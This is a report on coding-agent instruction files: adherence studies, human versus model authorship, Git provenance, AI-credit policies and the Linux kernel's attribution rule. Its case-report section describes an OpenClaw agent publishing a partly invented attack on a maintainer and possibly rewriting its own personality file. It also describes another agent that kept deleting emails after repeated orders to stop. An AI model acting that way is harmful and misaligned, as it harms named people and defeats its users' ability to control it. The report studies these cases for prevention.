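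### Two files that contradict each other

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a contradiction between two instruction files, with no sentence stating which took precedence. The CLAUDE.md required Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. No model wrote this comment without the instruction, so its presence showed that the agent had followed the rule. In some runs, Claude Code also loaded an AGENTS.md that prohibited comments of that kind inside functions.

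The contradiction made no difference. The agent added the comment to 63.7% of functions without the opposing rule and 64.1% with it, and a statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect by nearly twenty to one.

McMillan tested only one pair of rules, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore contradictions in general. One rule required a specific comment for a specific purpose, while the other was general advice about tidy code. The agent may have treated the comment as an exception. Xu and Wu's general sentence did override specific lines, but it was explicitly about disagreements. If both findings hold up, a rule's wording may matter more in such conflicts than which file it is in.

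McMillan's 1,650 sessions also cast doubt on some common advice about how to lay out these files:

- **Length.** In files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, the agent followed the rule for 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% of functions. The differences were within the range of chance.
- **Position.** Moving the rule from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom lowered the rate from 67.7% to 61.8%, which could also be chance.
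- **Number of files.** Adding an AGENTS.md and further files in subfolders had no detectable effect, although the study could have missed a small one.

The task mattered far more. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard, but to only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of about 5.6% for each additional function. McMillan had not set out to test this and noticed it while analysing the data. The decline was steep in one task and absent on average in another. If it applies to other kinds of rule, the agent is more likely to miss line 3 of the shop's file, because it has to disclose its use of AI at the end of its work.

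Even with no opposing rule, the agent left the comment out of roughly a third of functions. An agent that breaks a team's rule may have followed another instruction instead, or it may have lost track of the rule.

Both of McMillan's files belonged to the project. Neither that study nor Xu and Wu's tests a user's rule against a project's rule on the same subject, such as a private "never disclose AI use" against the shop's line 3. Xu and Wu come closest, but their sentence tells the agent how to choose between the project's file and its code, so it does not show that a private file generally overrides a shared one.

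### Whether the author makes a difference

The model doesn't see who wrote a line, so authorship can affect its work only through the line's content and wording. Files written by people and files written by models might still differ in quality. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of file on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. The agents did each task with no instruction file, with a file a model had just generated, and with the file the project's developers had committed. A task counted as a success if the agent's code passed all the tests. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average cost per task in US dollars.

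| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% (1.15) | 65.2% (1.33) | 70.3% (1.30) |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% (0.38) | 68.1% (0.57) | 68.1% (0.54) |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% (0.18) | 50.7% (0.20) | 55.8% (0.19) |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% (0.13) | 47.1% (0.15) | 53.6% (0.15) |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the model-written files lowered it by about two. Either change could be due to chance. The difference of about four points between the two kinds of file was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.038). Model-written files raised costs by an average of 23%, and developers' files by 19%. On a further 300 tasks from well-known projects, which had no developers' files to compare, model-written files again barely changed the success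 rate and raised costs by 20%.

The agents did respond to the files, using the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file of either kind, they also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the cost.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the developers' files did slightly better because they contained more new information, not because people write better instructions than models do. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects and repeated the test without Claude Code. The model-written files now raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file mostly repeats the existing documentation, so it helps only when that documentation is missing. Developers are more likely to write down things that an agent couldn't find elsewhere.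 On this account, a model that had such information could presumably write it down just as well.

This also bears on an objection that InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* quotes from a developer. The developer argued that the files are most valuable for knowledge that a model can't infer from the project, which accumulates slowly and is commoner in companies' private code than in small public projects. The public projects in the study can't settle that. (InfoQ's figures, a 4% gain for human-written files and a 3% loss for generated ones, come from an earlier version of the paper.)

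A more basic problem with the comparison is that a "developers' file" is whatever the project had committed, which can include text from generators, tools and agents, as Zarzycki's census shows. Gloaguen and colleagues were aware of this and ran a detector of AI-written text on the files. They found that the developers' files were shorter than the generated ones and less likely to be AI-written. They describe the developers' files as "human-written or edited", which is sensible but broad. The detector scored each file as a whole, so it can't show which lines came from a person.

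The experiment therefore compares newly generated files with files that people and models may both have written and that people chose to keep. If the developers' files did better because somebody had deleted the useless parts of an `/init` draft, the improvement came more from editing than from writing. A fairer test of authorship would have people and models write separate files from the same facts.

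Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to contradict the finding on cost. They had Codex redo 124 pull requests from 10 projects, each with at most 100 changed lines, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median output fell by 16.6%. They checked 50 results by eye for obvious failures but didn't otherwise evaluate whether the code was correct, and they didn't compare different kinds of author. They had also selected files that described the project's structure and conventions. A good description of a project may save time on small tasks.

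In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to explain the disagreement. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code's success rate was 53.3% without the AGENTS.md and 55.6% with it, while Codex's was 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Both differences are negligible, but the study was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time.

Khatri suggests that Lulla and colleagues tested Codex while Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude, but half of the agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' table are versions of Codex. Khatri also suggests that a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for the other, which is useful to anyone designing such experiments. Khatri's more convincing evidence comes from one project whose AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole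 suite less often (2.4 times per run instead of 3.7) and tended to finish sooner. An agent could otherwise learn how long the suite takes only by waiting, so the warning is equally useful whoever wrote it.

None of these studies tests whether an agent gives special weight to text it wrote itself. Gloaguen and colleagues came close when they gave the two weaker models, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, instruction files generated by stronger models instead of their own. Success rose by 2% on the well-known projects and fell by 3% on the others, so the models had no consistent advantage with their own text. But this comparison measured how useful the files were, and the models weren't told who wrote them. Xu and Wu switched off Claude Code's auto memory for their experiment, so it provides no evidence about notes that Claude knows it wrote.

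A direct test would need to keep the wording the same and change only the stated author. An agent could receive line 6 with a note that an earlier session had written it, with a maintainer's name, or with no author. The researchers would count how often the agent skipped the payments tests in each case.

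## Case reports of harm from files with several authors

In February 2026, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. A file called SOUL.md set out the agent's personality, and the person running the agent could not say where some of the file's lines had come from.

SOUL.md is a file that OpenClaw loads for each agent. OpenClaw is an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that lets a language model act for somebody around the clock and take instructions through chat apps. The file belongs to one agent and its operator (the person who sets up and runs the agent), and nobody has to approve changes to it. So the Rathbun case is evidence about what can happen when people, tools and an agent all write in a file without review, but much weaker evidence about an AGENTS.md that maintainers read before merging. OpenClaw's own guide reserves AGENTS.md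 for operating rules and SOUL.md for voice, stance and style.

According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, OpenClaw inserts SOUL.md into the system prompt, whereas Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message. AI companies prescribe that system prompts take priority over user messages, so an agent that edits its SOUL.md is writing text that ranks above its operator's chat messages.

### The rejected pull request

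On 10 February, an account called crabby-rathbun, then ten days old, opened a pull request in matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Longterm Wiki, the change replaced one function call with a faster one in three files, and the request included measurements of a 36% speedup. The pull request addressed an issue (a public description of a task) labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the account's website identified the account as an OpenClaw agent and the issue was meant for human contributors.

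Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this issue was also meant to teach a beginner, and that writing it up took longer than the fix would have. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged the code from anyone.

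The agent replied on 11 February with a link to a blog post that named Shambaugh in its title and accused the maintainer of gatekeeping. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short note that borrows Shambaugh's title, Willison (2026) quotes the comment posted with the link: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and included research on Shambaugh, some of it invented. The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its post.

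Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and described the whole episode as a social experiment. They had set the agent up on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders, and blog frequently about its work. After that, by their own account, they mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, they usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

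The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology to Shambaugh that begins with "if". The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for those six days, but published the agent's SOUL.md.

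### Who wrote the file

Much of the file can be traced by comparing it with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and the "Molty prompt" in OpenClaw's guide. Users paste that prompt into a chat to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md with more personality.

| Part of Rathbun's file | Closest match in the two texts |
|---|---|
| The opening, "You're not a chatbot" | Default |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | None |
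| Just answer; have strong opinions; be brief; call things out; swear when it lands; be funny | Molty prompt, often word for word |
| Be resourceful | Default, with swearing added |
| Don't stand down | None |
| Champion Free Speech | None |
| Don't be an asshole | None |
| Don't leak private matters | Default, reworded |
| Be a coding agent that people would want to use | Molty prompt, adapted |
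| Read and update these files; tell the user if you change this one | Default, word for word |

The default is largely machine-written. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger recalls that the first templates were dry, so he asked his own agent to rewrite them with its personality. "I didn't write any of those words," he says. A user who installs OpenClaw and changes nothing starts with values worded by Steinberger's agent.

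The six lines that match the Molty prompt probably have at least three authors: whoever wrote the prompt, the operator who pasted it, and the agent that rewrote it. A pronoun slip supports this. In the prompt, the user asks, "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." In most of the file, "you" is the agent, but in this sentence "you" is the user and "I" is the agent. An agent could easily make that mistake when turning a user's request into its own promise.

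It isn't clear when this happened. A post on the Indie Hackers forum, *OpenClaw的班味儿太重* (2026) (roughly, "OpenClaw smells too much of the office"), shows that people were sharing the prompt on 14 February, three days after the attack. The prompt may be older than the post. But the operator published the file on about 17 February, and the six lines could have entered it between those dates. In that case, the file that people have since analysed differs slightly from the one the agent had when it wrote about Shambaugh.

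Some text may also have been removed from Rathbun's file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a July 2026 copy of the default, has lines instructing the agent to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Rathbun's file has neither line. If the February default already contained them, they were removed, though not necessarily deliberately. The Molty prompt includes an instruction to delete every rule that sounds corporate, and an agent could well have judged that "ask before acting externally" did.

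By November, OpenClaw had reworded the caution so that the agent should check before public actions "nobody asked for". This probably wouldn't have stopped Rathbun, because the operator had asked it to blog and had told it to answer comments without asking.

### The two lines nobody could date

The two lines that readers most readily connect with the attack, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", have no match in either text. The first continues with an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". Shambaugh reports that the operator did not know when either line was introduced or modified, but mentioned that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked things up there.

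The file included an invitation for the agent to evolve the text and, as a safeguard for this situation, a request to tell the user about any change. Steinberger says he set the same condition when he let agents edit their soul files, and adds that he would notice a change anyway because he sees the agent's actions as it works. Rathbun's operator barely looked at what the agent was doing. The agent may have reported an edit in a message that the operator skimmed and forgot, or made one without reporting it. The operator may also have typed the lines and forgotten.

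The agent couldn't determine who wrote the soul document either. In a post about its configuration, it wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." It has no memory of earlier sessions, so it knows no more about the file's history than any other reader.

The only remaining evidence of authorship is spelling and style. Shambaugh points to "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelt "1st ammendment" in the free-speech line as signs of human writing, since language models rarely make such errors. Other lines read like typical AI prose.

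The punctuation may be another clue. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's public statement used curly apostrophes, while the agent's blog posts used straight ones, which suggested that the operator had written the statement in a word processor. In the copy of SOUL.md that Shambaugh published, every apostrophe is straight except the four in the "Don't stand down" line. Somebody may have typed that line on a phone or in a word processor and pasted it in.

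Both undated lines therefore contain weak evidence that a person wrote them, which favors the operator over the agent as their author. But this evidence shows at most who composed the words, and the agent could still have added them to the file. The misspelling would also appear if the agent had saved its operator's message verbatim or copied a sentence from a human's post on Moltbook. The apostrophes may have changed when somebody copied the file to a web page, though it would be odd for that to affect only one line.

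### Shambaugh's three hypotheses

Shambaugh set out three explanations of the attack, with odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds |
|---|---|
| Autonomous: the agent wrote and published the post, and the operator neither ordered nor approved it | 75% |
| Directed: the operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved | 20% |
| Human: a person wrote it, or prompted for it in an ordinary chat session | 5% |

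The evidence against a human author is strong. After Shambaugh asked for help with forensics, Robert Lehmann showed how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours into that period. The agent researched and wrote posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts also had the usual marks of AI text, such as heavy use of bold type, headings and dashes.

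Shambaugh mentions two points that suggest a human was behind the attack. An attack like this had never happened before, and a Tsinghua University study estimated that people posing as bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook. The study's finding is a reason to be suspicious of agents' posts in general, but it doesn't explain the 59 hours.

None of this shows whether the agent acted on its own or was directed. An operator could have sent one short message on Wednesday, and the agent would have left the same trail on GitHub. Willison made much the same point at the time. He wrote that the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

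Shambaugh has to rely on motives and testimony to choose between the two. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which is inconsistent with trolling. There was little reason to expect that the post would attract attention. The operator eventually came forward and said that the attack was unplanned. The agent had also written on GitHub that it received corrective guidance only after the incident.

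However, the operator is anonymous, offered a half-hearted apology, and waited six days. They could have made up the SOUL.md, and there are no public logs of their conversations with the agent. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread, which would have given the operator a motive, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely behind it.

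The agent's statement about the guidance adds little to the operator's, because the operator controlled the agent. It is also confused, since it gives the agent's own account name as the party that deployed it. So the case that the agent acted on its own rather than under direction depends heavily on how much one trusts the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious interest in the answer. Shambaugh's 75% for autonomy is reasonable, but a less trusting reader could accept the same facts and put the directed explanation well above 20%.

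### Why the authorship of the file matters

SOUL.md hardly matters if the operator ordered the attack. If the agent acted on its own, SOUL.md is the obvious candidate for what made it ready to attack a critic, so Shambaugh divides this second explanation according to who wrote the file.

One possibility is that the operator wrote the file more or less as published. In that case, the attack was a predictable result of a combative file and an inattentive operator, even if nobody intended it. The misspellings support this explanation, as does the operator's interest in playing down their own part. The rule about reporting changes also supports it, since an agent that had rewritten its own file should have mentioned it.

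In the other version, the agent changed the file gradually, influenced by how it started and by what it read. Researchers call this value drift. The evidence for it includes the default file's invitation to self-edit, the AI-sounding lines, the operator's claim to have given almost no guidance, and the agent's time on Moltbook. Shambaugh doesn't divide the 75% between the two versions and thinks the truth lies between them. In this view, the operator supplied several lines, the agent edited and added some, and nobody monitored the result closely.

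Whose values the file expressed depends on which version is correct. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the line expressed the operator's values, but if the agent added it without being asked, there is a strong case that it expressed the agent's.

A version history would have narrowed this down considerably. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh publicly asked whoever ran the agent for the history of its SOUL.md, but what the operator released was a single version. A series of dated copies would have shown:

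- whether the two undated lines were in the file on 11 February at all
- whether the lines from the Molty prompt arrived together, as they would after one pasted request
- whether either undated line appeared soon after the agent had been reading Moltbook
- whether anyone had removed a line about asking before acting in public.

Keeping such copies isn't difficult. Bau Lab, for example, has a dashboard of edits for its own OpenClaw agents. Dated copies alone wouldn't have shown who chose a line's wording. They also wouldn't have ruled out an order to attack, because such an order would be in the chat logs.

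Who wrote the combative lines matters a great deal to anybody who wants to prevent a repeat. If the operator wrote them, the remedy is to write a better file and pay attention to the agent. If the agent gradually added them through its own edits, a well-written file offers little protection until somebody stops the agent from editing it. Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario ultimately doesn't matter, because personalised harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way, and this is true for the next victim.

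### Rules that were present and didn't hold

The section of Rathbun's file headed "The Only Real Rule" began with "Don't be an asshole". Another instruction was to favor "charm over cruelty". Most people would read the attack as breaking both, so the system prompt already contained a rule against this sort of conduct.

The same file also gave the agent reasons to go ahead. Its instructions were to call things out, push back and never stand down when right, and everything apart from the one rule was "fair game". Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. It contains no jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone. The rule against being an asshole leaves the model to decide what counts as being one, and an agent that sees a rejected pull request as discrimination can regard a denunciation as a principled stand.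 The file doesn't show whether Rathbun's model reasoned this way.

Matplotlib had its own rule reserving the issue for people, but an agent would have to look for it in the project's policy and the issue discussion. SOUL.md was in the model's context from the start. A project can't rely on a contribution policy to restrain an agent whose operator has told it to find bugs and open pull requests if the agent never reads the policy or treats it as just another document.

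A second OpenClaw incident from the same month involved a much clearer instruction. Willison reproduces the account of a user who asked an agent to look through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told to. The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Over the next three minutes, the user asked what it was doing, told it not to, and then typed "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to clear everything old. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

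The same request had been working well on a small test inbox. The length of the job may have made the difference. A big job fills the context window, and agent software commonly makes room by summarising the earlier part of the conversation, which can leave out an instruction that appeared once in the chat. A standing rule in SOUL.md is safer from this because OpenClaw puts the file in the prompt again on every turn. A permission setting that blocked deletions would have been safer still.

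This incident is less informative about mixed authorship, because the person who gave the instruction was also the one who lost the emails. It is still a useful comparison because the agent broke a rule that was hard to misread. Everybody knew who had written the rule, so better records of who wrote what would not have helped.

Outsiders can also plant rules in text that agents load. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), Willison cited this risk when he named this kind of software the most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster".

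### What case reports can establish

The Rathbun case shows that an agent with a fairly mild, plain-English personality file and almost no supervision can publish an attack on a named person. One well-documented example is enough to establish that this can happen. If the directed explanation is right, the case shows only that such an agent will do it when asked.

This case can't show how often such harm happens, because the cases that become known are unusual. Shambaugh, who describes having been "a uniquely well-prepared first target", had already experimented with coding agents, recognised that one had written the attack, and had time to publish a reply the same day. The agent also posted its attack in public and linked to it. Harm from an ordinary AGENTS.md would rarely leave such a public record. If line 6 of the shop's file let a payments bug through, somebody would fix the bug, probably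 without opening the instruction file to find out why the tests hadn't run.

The number of reports about an incident doesn't show how well it has been confirmed, either. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page lists one incident, number 1373, with six reports. Press accounts of the case draw heavily on Shambaugh's posts and the operator's statement, so they don't independently confirm it. The roles are also unclear in the database, which lists MJ Rathbun both as an implicated system and as a deployer, alongside an "unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun", and includes SOUL.md among the implicated systems.

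The cause of harm is the hardest thing to establish from a case report. Theahura, a writer whom Shambaugh quotes, thinks the lines about being a god and championing free speech may have prompted the agent's attack. But nobody knows what the agent would have done without them, and the rejection, the model and the instruction to blog could each have contributed. A researcher could replay the rejection many times, with and without the suspect lines, and count the attacks. The test would have to cover several models, because the operator kept switching models and nobody has identified which one wrote the post. Even a clear difference would show only that such lines can lead an agent to attack someone. To show that they did so on 11 February, the researcher would first need to know that they were in the file that day.

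## What provenance records can and cannot show

A team that keeps AGENTS.md in Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, has the dated copies that were missing in the Rathbun case. Anyone with access can look up which lines the file held on a given day. That leaves four questions about each line:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who composed it? | Co-author credits, line-level records of AI authorship, chat logs |
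| Who approved it? | Sign-offs and pull-request reviews |
| Why did somebody add it? | Commit messages, pull-request discussions, comments in the file |
| Did it cause a particular action? | Repeated runs of the task with and without the line |

Most people start with the name on the commit, which answers none of these reliably.

### What Git and GitHub record

`git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line of a file, with that commit's author and date. That author may only have fixed a comma in a line someone else wrote.

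Every Git commit has an author field, for whoever made the change, and a committer field, for whoever put it into the history in its present form. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that someone else emailed. Git normally fills in both fields from settings on the user's computer and takes the dates from that computer's clock. It doesn't check either, so a developer can commit under any name or date.

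Commit messages can end with trailers, which are lines in a fixed format. A `Co-authored-by` trailer credits an additional author, and Claude Code adds one for Claude by default. In many projects, a `Signed-off-by` trailer means that the named person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the work. Both trailers are ordinary text that anyone can add or delete before the commit becomes part of the shared version.

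A signed commit is harder to fake than an unsigned one. Its cryptographic signature shows that the commit was signed with a particular private key and hasn't been altered since. But an agent working on a developer's machine can often use the developer's key, and the signature would look the same as if the developer had signed.

GitHub also lets a project name owners for particular files and block any change to those files until an owner approves it. This provides the best record of approval, but GitHub stores it outside the Git history, so a downloaded copy of the repository doesn't include it. The approval also covers a whole pull request, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer read a particular line.

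### Tracing the shop's six lines

Suppose somebody runs `git blame` on the shop's AGENTS.md:

| Line | Whom `git blame` names | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | The developer who set up the project | `/init` composed the line |
| 2. Read the framework's docs | A developer who was working on the checkout page | The framework's server inserted the line, and the developer committed every changed file at once |
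| 3. Disclose AI use in pull requests | The maintainer who opened the pull request | The other maintainers argued over it and agreed |
| 4. Don't mention AI in commits | The developer who wrote it | Nobody reviewed it |
| 5. Use the listed mirror | The outside contributor | A maintainer merged it, and somebody else may have chosen the mirror's address |
| 6. Skip the payments tests | The developer who was tired of waiting | The agent chose the words |

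Line 6 is attributed to a person because an agent on a developer's machine normally commits with the developer's Git settings. Claude's usual trailer would have shown the agent's involvement, but line 4 forbids it.

The command names the right composer for lines 4 and 5, and one of several for line 3, assuming these people wrote the lines themselves. The contributor could have copied line 5 from a blog or a chatbot, and the record would look the same.

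Squashing a pull request's commits into one can lose more information. Suppose the pull request containing line 5 had eight commits that corrected spelling and one with the message "Add mirror for slow downloads". If the maintainer squashes them, GitHub merges a single commit, perhaps called "Fix typos", and the project's main history no longer includes the only stated reason for line 5. The reason may remain on the pull request's page while the project is on GitHub, but readers would have to think to look there.

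Reformatting is less serious because Git keeps the older versions. If a developer turns the numbered list into bullet points, `git blame` names that developer for all six lines, but a reader can run the command again from the commit before the change. Git can also skip commits that only reformat, if somebody maintains a list of them.

Files outside version control have no commit history to check. A developer's CLAUDE.local.md and Claude's auto memory both enter the model's context, but neither leaves a record in the repository. If one of them led an agent to skip the payments tests, a colleague investigating would find line 6 in AGENTS.md and probably stop there.

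The shop could improve its records by requiring a maintainer's approval for every change to AGENTS.md. Lines 4 and 6 would then have a named approver. Line 5 already has one, but the maintainer who merged it may never have noticed it.

### The disagreement over crediting AI

Crediting AI tools could fill some of these gaps, but projects disagree about whether they want it. In the census, rules about commit messages prohibit such credit more often than they require it. The reverse is true for pull requests. Of the repositories with rules about pull-request descriptions, Zarzycki found that 5.8% require contributors to disclose AI use and 1.9% prohibit disclosure. These are mostly different projects from the ones that ban credit in commits, so the shop is unusual in having both line 3 and line 4. The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on a language model's uncorrected classifications.

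Policies for human contributors favour disclosure more clearly. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 popular repositories, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and classified 281 AI policies by hand. Of these policies, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% explicitly don't require it, and the rest give no guidance on disclosure. In an earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) classified 51% as requiring disclosure. That count was somewhat generous, since their examples of required disclosure include Electron's policy, which only encourages it.

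Projects that require disclosure don't agree on its form. Hora and colleagues counted 105 disclosure locations named in policies, of which 68 were pull-request descriptions and only 28 were commit messages. Nextcloud requires both, with an `Assisted-by` trailer on each commit that contains AI-assisted content. Some projects ask for the tool's name, some for an account of how the contributor used it, and a few for the model version. Hora and Robbes also found vague thresholds, such as "significant" or "meaningful" use, so contributors must judge whether a one-line addition to AGENTS.md counts.

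The preference for disclosing AI use in pull-request descriptions limits what file histories can show. A description normally stays on GitHub, so a contributor can follow the rule and leave no record of AI use in the commit. The description also covers the whole contribution, so "I used Claude for parts of this" doesn't show whether Claude wrote line 6.

Agents may never see these policies. Hora and colleagues found them in the contribution guidelines of 228 repositories but in the agent instruction files of only 34. The figure of 34 is probably too low, because they checked only instruction files containing the word "policy". They would have missed the policy in line 3 of the shop's AGENTS.md, because the file doesn't use that word.

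A project may ban credit to AI models without trying to hide their use. The Python library requests accepts work done with language models, but contributors must remove any co-author tags for the model and "take full ownership of every line", presumably because crediting Claude suggests that someone other than the contributor is answerable for the code. ClickHouse, a database project that doesn't require disclosure, compares AI to an editor or a keyboard, tools that people don't credit either.

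Whatever the motive, a ban on credit removes evidence. If Claude made 40 of the last 100 commits to AGENTS.md, a project that keeps Claude Code's default setting would have 40 marked commits, while one that bans credit would have none. There would also be none in a project whose developers use an agent that adds no trailer, or in one where people did everything by hand. This is why the marks in the census mostly point to Claude. They are much better evidence of one product's default setting than of AI use in general. The only clue a ban leaves is the ban itself, since a team has little reason to write line 4 unless agents are making commits.

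Contributors rarely volunteer that they used generative AI. Before agents routinely signed their commits, *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) searched a curated sample of more than 250,000 repositories for developers' mentions of using generative AI. It found 1,292 mentions in 156 repositories.

Projects also change their rules. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted to AI policy, nearly all created in 2026, and found that projects had already revised 51% of them. To interpret a missing trailer, a reader therefore needs to know whether the project required one when the commit was made.

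### The Linux kernel's attribution rule

The Linux kernel adopted a strict provenance rule and dropped it within a year. The first version of its *AI Coding Assistants*, which took effect in early 2026, required a trailer naming the agent and the exact model, for example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. It also prohibited agents from adding `Signed-off-by`, because only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin.

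On the developers' mailing list in July, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He wouldn't guess whether the information would ever be useful for either purpose. About 5% of the commits in the latest test version carried the trailer, and he thought the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

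Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wanted the trailer for another reason. He didn't care which model it named, but wanted a signal that a patch needed a different kind of review. David Hildenbrand (2026) found it little help even for that, because he couldn't tell whether somebody had used a model when the trailer was missing, or how they had used it when the trailer was there. Christian Brauner, another developer, objected that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM".

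Corbet circulated Brauner's change for comment and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before applying patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied by suggesting a list of what the model had done, such as `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, and noted that a line in AGENTS.md could tell agents to add it. By September the Linux kernel policy required only `Assisted-by: LLM`, without Ryabitsev's list. That met Brauner's objection but gave up both uses Corbet had described, since nobody can trace a particular model's commits from the word "LLM".

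Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 leading developers met in Prague on 8 October and agreed to drop the trailer. It was on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the current development cycle, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors were using language models. Some people had never read the rule, and others left the trailer out on purpose, partly because they feared a backlash. Sasha Levin, who had earlier proposed an AGENTS.md so that agents would credit themselves correctly, posted the patch that removed the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman had also come to support removal.

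Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, defended the change on principle. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* describes his view that a language model is a tool like a compiler, and that what matters is whether people understand what they submit.

The low compliance was reason enough without the principle. Suppose that half of all patches had AI help and 10% carried the trailer, all of them AI-assisted. Out of 100 patches, 90 would have no trailer, and 40 of those (44%) would still be AI-assisted, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a missing trailer. But the labelled share had roughly doubled since July, so the rule may have been starting to work, unless developers were simply using more AI.

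By November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution. Agents still may not sign off on patches, and the human who submits a patch must review the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Commits therefore still record who approved a change, but developers are no longer asked to record there who wrote it. Attendees at the meeting suggested that developers describe how they made a patch in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. This helps the reviewer at the time, but a person who runs `git blame` five years later would have to find the email.

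### Line-level records of AI authorship

A trailer applies to a whole commit, which may contain one line from an agent and fifty from a person. Several software companies support a finer record. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for noting which parts of a file came from AI, and the draft, version 0.1.0, is dated January 2026. As Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* puts it, the format records which lines, which AI and which conversation. A user's summary on Cursor's forum, *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, lists the contents in more detail:

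- the version of the repository
- the path of the file and the range of lines
- the model, and the conversation in which it wrote them
- a content hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text.

None of this is specific to program code, so a tool could keep the same kind of record for AGENTS.md. The entry for line 6 would name a Claude model and link to the session in which a developer asked for something about those slow tests. It would show who wrote the line and much of the reason for it, and `git blame` can't show either. It wouldn't show that anyone else on the team approved the line.

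In a post of 29 January, Cognition (2026), the company behind the Windsurf editor, listed itself, Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google's Jules, Amp and OpenCode among the supporters. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on that list. Being listed as a supporter also does not show that a company uses the format. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated the proposal "Assess" and reported early interest from teams that need to trace changes better. Nobody seems to have published a count of the projects that keep these records, so there is no basis for calling the format a standard in practice.

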